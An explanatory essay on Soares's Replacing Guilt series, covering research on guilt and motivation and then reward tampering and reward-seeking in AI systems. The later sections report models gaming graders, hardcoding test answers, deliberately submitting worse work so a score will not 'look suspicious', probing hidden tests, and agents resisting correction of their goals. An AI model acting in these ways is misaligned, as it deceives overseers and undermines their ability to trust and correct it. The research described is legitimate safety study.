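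Akash thinks that nearly everyone they know should spend five minutes finding out whether the Replacing Guilt series might help them, and puts the allegory's closing message in the second-highest tier of *An unofficial Replacing Guilt tier list*. But neither Akash nor another LessWrong user who wrote a long summary of the series struggles much with guilt, so their praise is good evidence that the essays are clear and interesting, but weaker evidence that they relieve guilt.

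Lynette Bye (2021), in *Resources on mental health and finding a therapist*, recommends the series to effective altruists who feel guilty about not doing enough. Because that guilt is specific, the later essays are more relevant to it than the allegory. Brennan (2026), in *Coping with shame*, applies an idea from those later essays, that guilt works when the prospect of feeling it prevents the act, so the guilt never occurs. Guilt stops Brennan from punching babies, but it hasn't stopped them from being chronically late. Much of their daily guilt concerns real faults, such as applying for a passport so late that they lost a day's writing. Brennan concludes that this guilt is useless but still feels it every day, having made "at best" some progress.

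### When nothing seems worth wanting

A LessWrong commenter imagines the robot waking up one day and no longer caring about stamps. It might then ask why it ever wanted them. The commenter suspects that many people who look for explanations of their goals do so because they have lost the desire to pursue them. The allegory does not address such a person's problem, because they may accept that an agent can care about the world and still find nothing in it that they want to change.

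Soares would tell them to listen to the feeling that something is missing. That may help someone whose belief in a theory about human selfishness keeps them from recognizing their own wishes. For others, the emptiness may have led them to the theory, in which case refuting it will do little. They may also have depression. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* notes that exaggerated guilt is a diagnostic symptom of the disorder, and depression often takes away interest in things as well. A person with both symptoms could easily mistake them for listless guilt and look for a cause to work for when they need treatment.

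Even people who want something may not act on it. *Thoughts on The Replacing Guilt Series* argues that motivation grows out of experience. People can make themselves start a task, and the small rewards of reaching each milestone will often keep them going, although they will probably burn out if they keep forcing themselves for long. Its author therefore thinks that trying a goal matters more than which goal people pick. Soares agrees that finding a cause is only a beginning, but he wants people to look for one before they start the work. Someone who can't tell what moves them might learn more from volunteering at a food bank for a month than from imagining they are omnipotent.

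Tristan Williams, who gave up on the series after its first part and later returned to it, found little guidance on how to drop one's "shoulds". Williams thought the advice suited people with full control over their emotions. This criticism seems partly fair for an instruction such as "just stop", but less so for the later essays, where Soares advises changing the circumstances of a habit because willpower is unreliable.

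Soares's series was the biggest inspiration for Richard Ngo's *Replacing Fear* (2023), but Ngo treats guilt as one example of motivation by fear, and often not the most noticeable one. If he is right, some people who stop feeling guilty will find that they were mainly afraid of rejection.

### Evidence on guilt and motivation

Psychologists have studied a contrast close to Soares's in self-determination theory, which ranks motives by how far people experience them as their own. *Testing self-supportive strategies to regulate autonomy and motivation* (2024) describes three of the main types. Introjected motivation comes from internal pressure, such as worry about guilt or self-worth. Identified motivation comes from endorsing the value of an activity, and intrinsic motivation comes from finding the activity itself satisfying.

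In these terms, much of what Soares calls intrinsic motivation is identified motivation. Someone who writes grant proposals to pay for malaria nets wants the nets and may hate the paperwork. Findings about people who enjoy what they do may not apply to such a person.

The difference matters for how long people keep going. *Exercise, physical activity, and self-determination theory* (2012), a systematic review, reports that most of the studies favouring identified motivation measured people only once. A few studies, including experiments lasting several years, found intrinsic motivation critical for sticking with exercise. The review recommends encouraging both. If the same holds for working on a cause, caring about the cause may get people started, but they will probably also need to enjoy some of the work to keep going.

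*Perfectionism and Adolescent Athletes' Burnout* (2024) cites research linking intrinsic motivation to less burnout. The motivational state most strongly related to burnout is amotivation, in which people see no connection between their actions and the results. Amotivation is close to believing that one can't matter, so Soares has some support for treating that belief as harmful. The link between amotivation and burnout is also a reason not to take away someone's guilt before they have another motive. But these are correlations, and burnout could make people feel that their efforts achieve nothing.

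Other research suggests that guilt can be useful. According to *Shame on Me! Self-Conscious Emotions and Big Five Personality Traits*, guilt concerns a particular act and makes people want to apologize and repair the damage, whereas shame concerns the whole self and makes them want to hide. The psychologist June Tangney argues that guilt is mostly a good emotion, partly because it goes with empathy. "I'm wasting my life" sounds more like shame, so Soares may be right that replacing that thought with regret about one particular evening helps. Tangney's view counts against removing guilt altogether, though Soares largely accepts this by keeping the jolt.

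Nobody appears to have tested the series itself. One Goodreads reviewer wanted Soares to do more to show that guilt makes people less productive, and his case rests largely on his own experience and that of people he knows. A trial could recruit people with listless guilt, give half of them the essays immediately and the other half three months later, and compare how guilty the two groups feel and how much they have done. It should follow up everyone who stops reading or stops working, because enthusiastic reviews are most likely to miss them.

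## What the argument implies for the goals of AI systems

An AI system clever enough to run factories is probably clever enough to fake the data about what they produce. One LessWrong user therefore asked why a machine meant to make paperclips would turn matter into paperclips and fight the people trying to stop it, when it could much more easily feed false data to its own sensors.

The replies came close to Soares's argument. If the machine's utility function scores sensor readings, it will take over the sensor. If the function scores the state of the world, fake readings are worthless to it, because its world model will still contain no new paperclips. One reply also claimed that every AI must work the second way, since it would always know which data it had faked. But a machine with the counter design would know that too, and would fake the data anyway.

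### Hay's stamp collector

Another reply linked to a video about a different stamp-collecting AI from the one in Soares's essay. The AI in the video goes back to Nick Hay's older story "The Stamp Collecting Device", which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* quotes at length. In the story, a stamp collector connects a device to the internet for a year. For every sequence of data it could send, the device predicts how the world would end up and counts the stamps collected. It then sends the sequence with the highest count.

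Nothing in the design makes the device settle for 170,000 stamps or notice that its owner didn't intend it to infect the internet, and the story ends with a world full of stamps.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, brought the stamp collector to a wide audience. In Dalcol's (2021) retelling, the AI can outbid people on eBay and later becomes a "murder machine". Dalcol finds such stories bizarre and worries that some beliefs about AI could be self-fulfilling.

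Hay's device has the same design as Soares's robot. It wouldn't send a virus that set every number in every computer to its maximum, because that would bring in no stamps. The device is dangerous because it pursues real stamps and nothing else. Soares's argument therefore gives no reason to hope that a powerful AI would harmlessly fool itself.

Most AI research on this question reached the same conclusion without drawing on the essay. Daniel Dewey published a formal version of the argument in 2011, four years before the essay. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, builds on Dewey, and Byrnes quotes Demski. Turner, discussed below, argues from how training changes a system. Most discussion of how the essay itself relates to AI comes from its commenters on LessWrong.

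### Judging the future by the present rule

Demski explains Dewey's idea with a box that gives out rewards. Suppose the box has a camera pointed at a bin, and gives a cleaning robot one point for each piece of litter the camera shows there at the end of the day. The robot could spend the day picking up 40 pieces, or it could rewire the box to give 1,000 points whatever the camera shows.

Write E[x | a] for the average value of x that the agent expects if it takes action a. The two kinds of agent are:

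**Reward maximizer:** choose the action a with the largest E[r | a], where r is the reward the box will hand out.

An observation-utility agent chooses the action a with the largest E[U(o) | a], where o is what follows from the action and U is the rule the box uses now.

The reward maximizer expects 40 points from cleaning and 1,000 from rewiring the box, so it rewires the box. The observation-utility agent scores both futures by the box's current rule. Cleaning scores 40, and rewiring scores 0 because the bin would stay empty, so the agent cleans. Both agents know exactly what the rewiring would do. They choose differently because the reward maximizer treats the box as something it can change, while the observation-utility agent uses the box's current rule to compare possible changes.

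One critic told Dewey that any such agent would in practice be a reward maximizer. Dewey answered that the two would behave differently, because a reward maximizer may manipulate whoever gives it rewards.

Dewey's design protects the scoring rule from tampering better than it protects the evidence the rule uses. Suppose the robot could also hang a photograph of 100 pieces of litter in front of the camera. If the rule scores predicted camera images, even an agent that would never touch the box would give the photograph 100 points.

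| What the agent scores | Clean | Rewire the box | Hang up the photograph | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points the box will award | 40 | 1,000 | 100 | Rewire |
| Predicted camera image, by the present rule | 40 | 0 | 100 | Photograph |
| Predicted contents of the bin, by the present rule | 40 | 0 | 0 | Clean |

Only the agent in the last row resembles Soares's robot. To build it, somebody has to write a rule about litter itself rather than pictures of litter.

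An agent with a goal about the world can still cause trouble if the goal is wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines agents that judge simulated futures by their present reward function, a design it credits to Schmidhuber. Such an agent has little incentive to tamper with that function. But if the agent considers that the function might change, it has a reason to protect it. In one example, the agent's best strategy is to avoid the user, leave its reward function alone and keep gathering rocks, which would make it hard for a user who wanted diamonds to correct the agent.

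The reward maximizer would be no safer. Byrnes points out that an AI planning to feed itself reward would expect people to shut it down and repair it, so it might first try to seize the power grid, or much more.

### Tying a goal to the world

Soares's robot already has a world model with stamps in it and a program that counts them. In 2015, a LessWrong commenter objected that, for AI, this skips the work "yet-to-be-done", because nobody had designed algorithms to make a system's goals correspond to the world and not just to its model of the world.

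Soares could reply that he set out to show that such a goal is possible, and that an allegory for people who feel guilty needn't explain how to engineer one. That answers the objection to the essay, but the engineering problem remains. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to end in disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, argued that developers train systems on sense data and reward, and that nobody knows how to use these to give a system goals about particular things in the environment. He allowed that a system might end up with a goal about something in the environment by accident.

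Soares didn't think the task was easy either. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to train an AI that cares about diamonds. The AI would practise on tasks ranging from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving difficult mazes. Each success would bring it near a diamond and earn it a reward. Turner wanted an AI that would make lots of real diamonds, not a pure diamond maximizer, which he considers an unnatural thing to aim for.

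Soares objected that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that heads for diamonds. If the tasks demanded real thought, he argued, the rewards would also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might also learn to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond, rather than diamonds themselves. He also saw no reason to expect the AI to favor diamonds once it began to reflect on its conflicting goals.

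Turner asked why the AI would want glittering things instead of diamonds, rather than both. He also argued that an AI that mainly wanted diamonds would reject any change to its goals that it expected to lead to fewer diamonds. Soares's robot rejects the tampering for the same reason. But this protects a goal the AI already has, and Soares doubted that the training would produce the right goal.

One commenter on Soares's reply asked whether people will stop having children as they grow more capable, just because evolution also gave them quirks such as curiosity. Another pointed out that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, often because they put their effort into other things they want. This gives Soares's worry some support, since greater ability can help side goals more than the goal the process selected for.

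### What reward does to a trained system

In 2022 Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these needn't have anything to do with reward. On this view, a system trained with rewards won't necessarily come to want reward, though many people have assumed it will. Turner, who wrote his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, had believed this himself.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. As it does so, the robot's network is probably processing the trash and how to grab it, so the training strengthens those computations. Later the robot may work out that the button causes the reward. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since the training has never strengthened a plan to get reward. He also asks why we wouldn't expect the robot to start caring about blue walls if it had worked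 in a blue room.

Turner disagrees with the common reply that training must produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. Suppose a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object in the room. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects, so Turner concludes that we can't tell from selection alone which of these the robot will pursue.

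Turner's test resembles the one in the allegory. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. For a person eating pizza, the choice would be between the pleasure without the pizza and the pizza without the pleasure. Turner suspects that most people would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. Like Byrnes, he thinks most people have only a weak drive for reward itself.

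The pseudonymous writer gwern objects that Turner's thesis covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of systems, and that people and language models do optimize reward. One of gwern's examples uses two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the reward has moved to the right one. A network that also receives the history of its rewards can learn to detect the change and switch levers after perhaps five failures, without further training. The same simple training method can therefore produce a system that tracks reward while it acts.

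The lever example shows that a simple training method can produce more than simple habits. But the levers serve no purpose except to deliver reward, so the example can't show whether a system would give up a task for the sake of reward. Testing that requires a case where doing the task and getting the reward call for different actions.

### Turner's reassessment

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by hardcoding the answers that a test expected. Many readers asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He answered that the term "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, where a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, and reward optimization, where it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He considered almost all the reward hacking observed by then to be specification gaming.

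As evidence, Turner cites "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", an experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials, which is good evidence that it had no strong drive to tamper. The result is weaker evidence against subtler forms of reward-seeking, since a system can choose its answers to please the grader without changing the reward function. Turner accepts that researchers had no data on those forms.

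Turner also came to think reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. His original argument assumed that a system would develop other goals before it learned what reward was, much as children love their friends before they hear about dopamine. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. That text also includes claims that clever AIs always seek reward, and models may come to behave that way as a result, which is close to Dalcol's worry about self-fulfilling beliefs. Turner now also thinks that developers could easily make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

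Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. To prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a system that chooses to get reward without doing the task more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. This behaviour must not come from instructions or demonstrations that teach the system to maximize reward. Turner also makes a prediction about whether such behaviour would appear without the influence of what the model had read about AI.

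### Models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents the best recent test of the subtler forms of reward-seeking. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

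The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader favours one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how the two copies behaved. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have recognized the test.

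The documents had to give the two authorities opposite preferences because models infer what one authority wants from what the other wants. In earlier trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. When the authorities' preferences were opposed, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models was trying to please, at least on short programming tasks.

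The team then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the job finished |
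|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise far less often in the second case, whereas a model that put its developers' wishes first would have broken it more often. The documents didn't teach the late version to lie, because it was already breaking the promise at about the higher rate before it saw any of them. It became honest when it learned that honesty would score well. The late versions also sided with the grader more often on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code.

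This fits Turner's 2025 view better than his 2022 one, because the grader's influence on the model grew during training. It doesn't refute his prediction, because the model finished the job when it broke its promise and did not try to change the reward signal. The study also doesn't show whether a model pursues a good grade for its own sake or as a means to something else, and most of its tests involve programming.

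A model that pursues a grader's verdict has a goal about the world, because the verdict is outside the model, just as the stamps are outside the robot. The problem is that its developers wanted it to have a different goal, which Soares's contrast between the head and the world doesn't quite capture.

Newer models have also shown signs of this. Højmark and colleagues cite a report that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted worse work, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal signals that track the grader even when the model doesn't mention one. Suppressing those signals changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Højmark and colleagues also report that the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into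 its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

Reward may be only one of several things such models could come to want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, argues that training could equally favour a model that wants whatever gets it selected. One kind wants high reward for the whole task, another wants each action reinforced, and a third will give up reward to be deployed. In May, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like what these motives would produce.

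Redwood Research suggests detecting the first kind with an "honest test" that closely resembles the offer in Soares's story. Developers would give a model real control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its present reward should accept if it believed the offer. One that wanted to be deployed would probably refuse because it would expect the developers to reject a model that tampers, so it would act like the stamp collector without caring about the stamps. Developers who trained their models to refuse would make the test useless, since a reward-seeking model might learn not to trust the offer.
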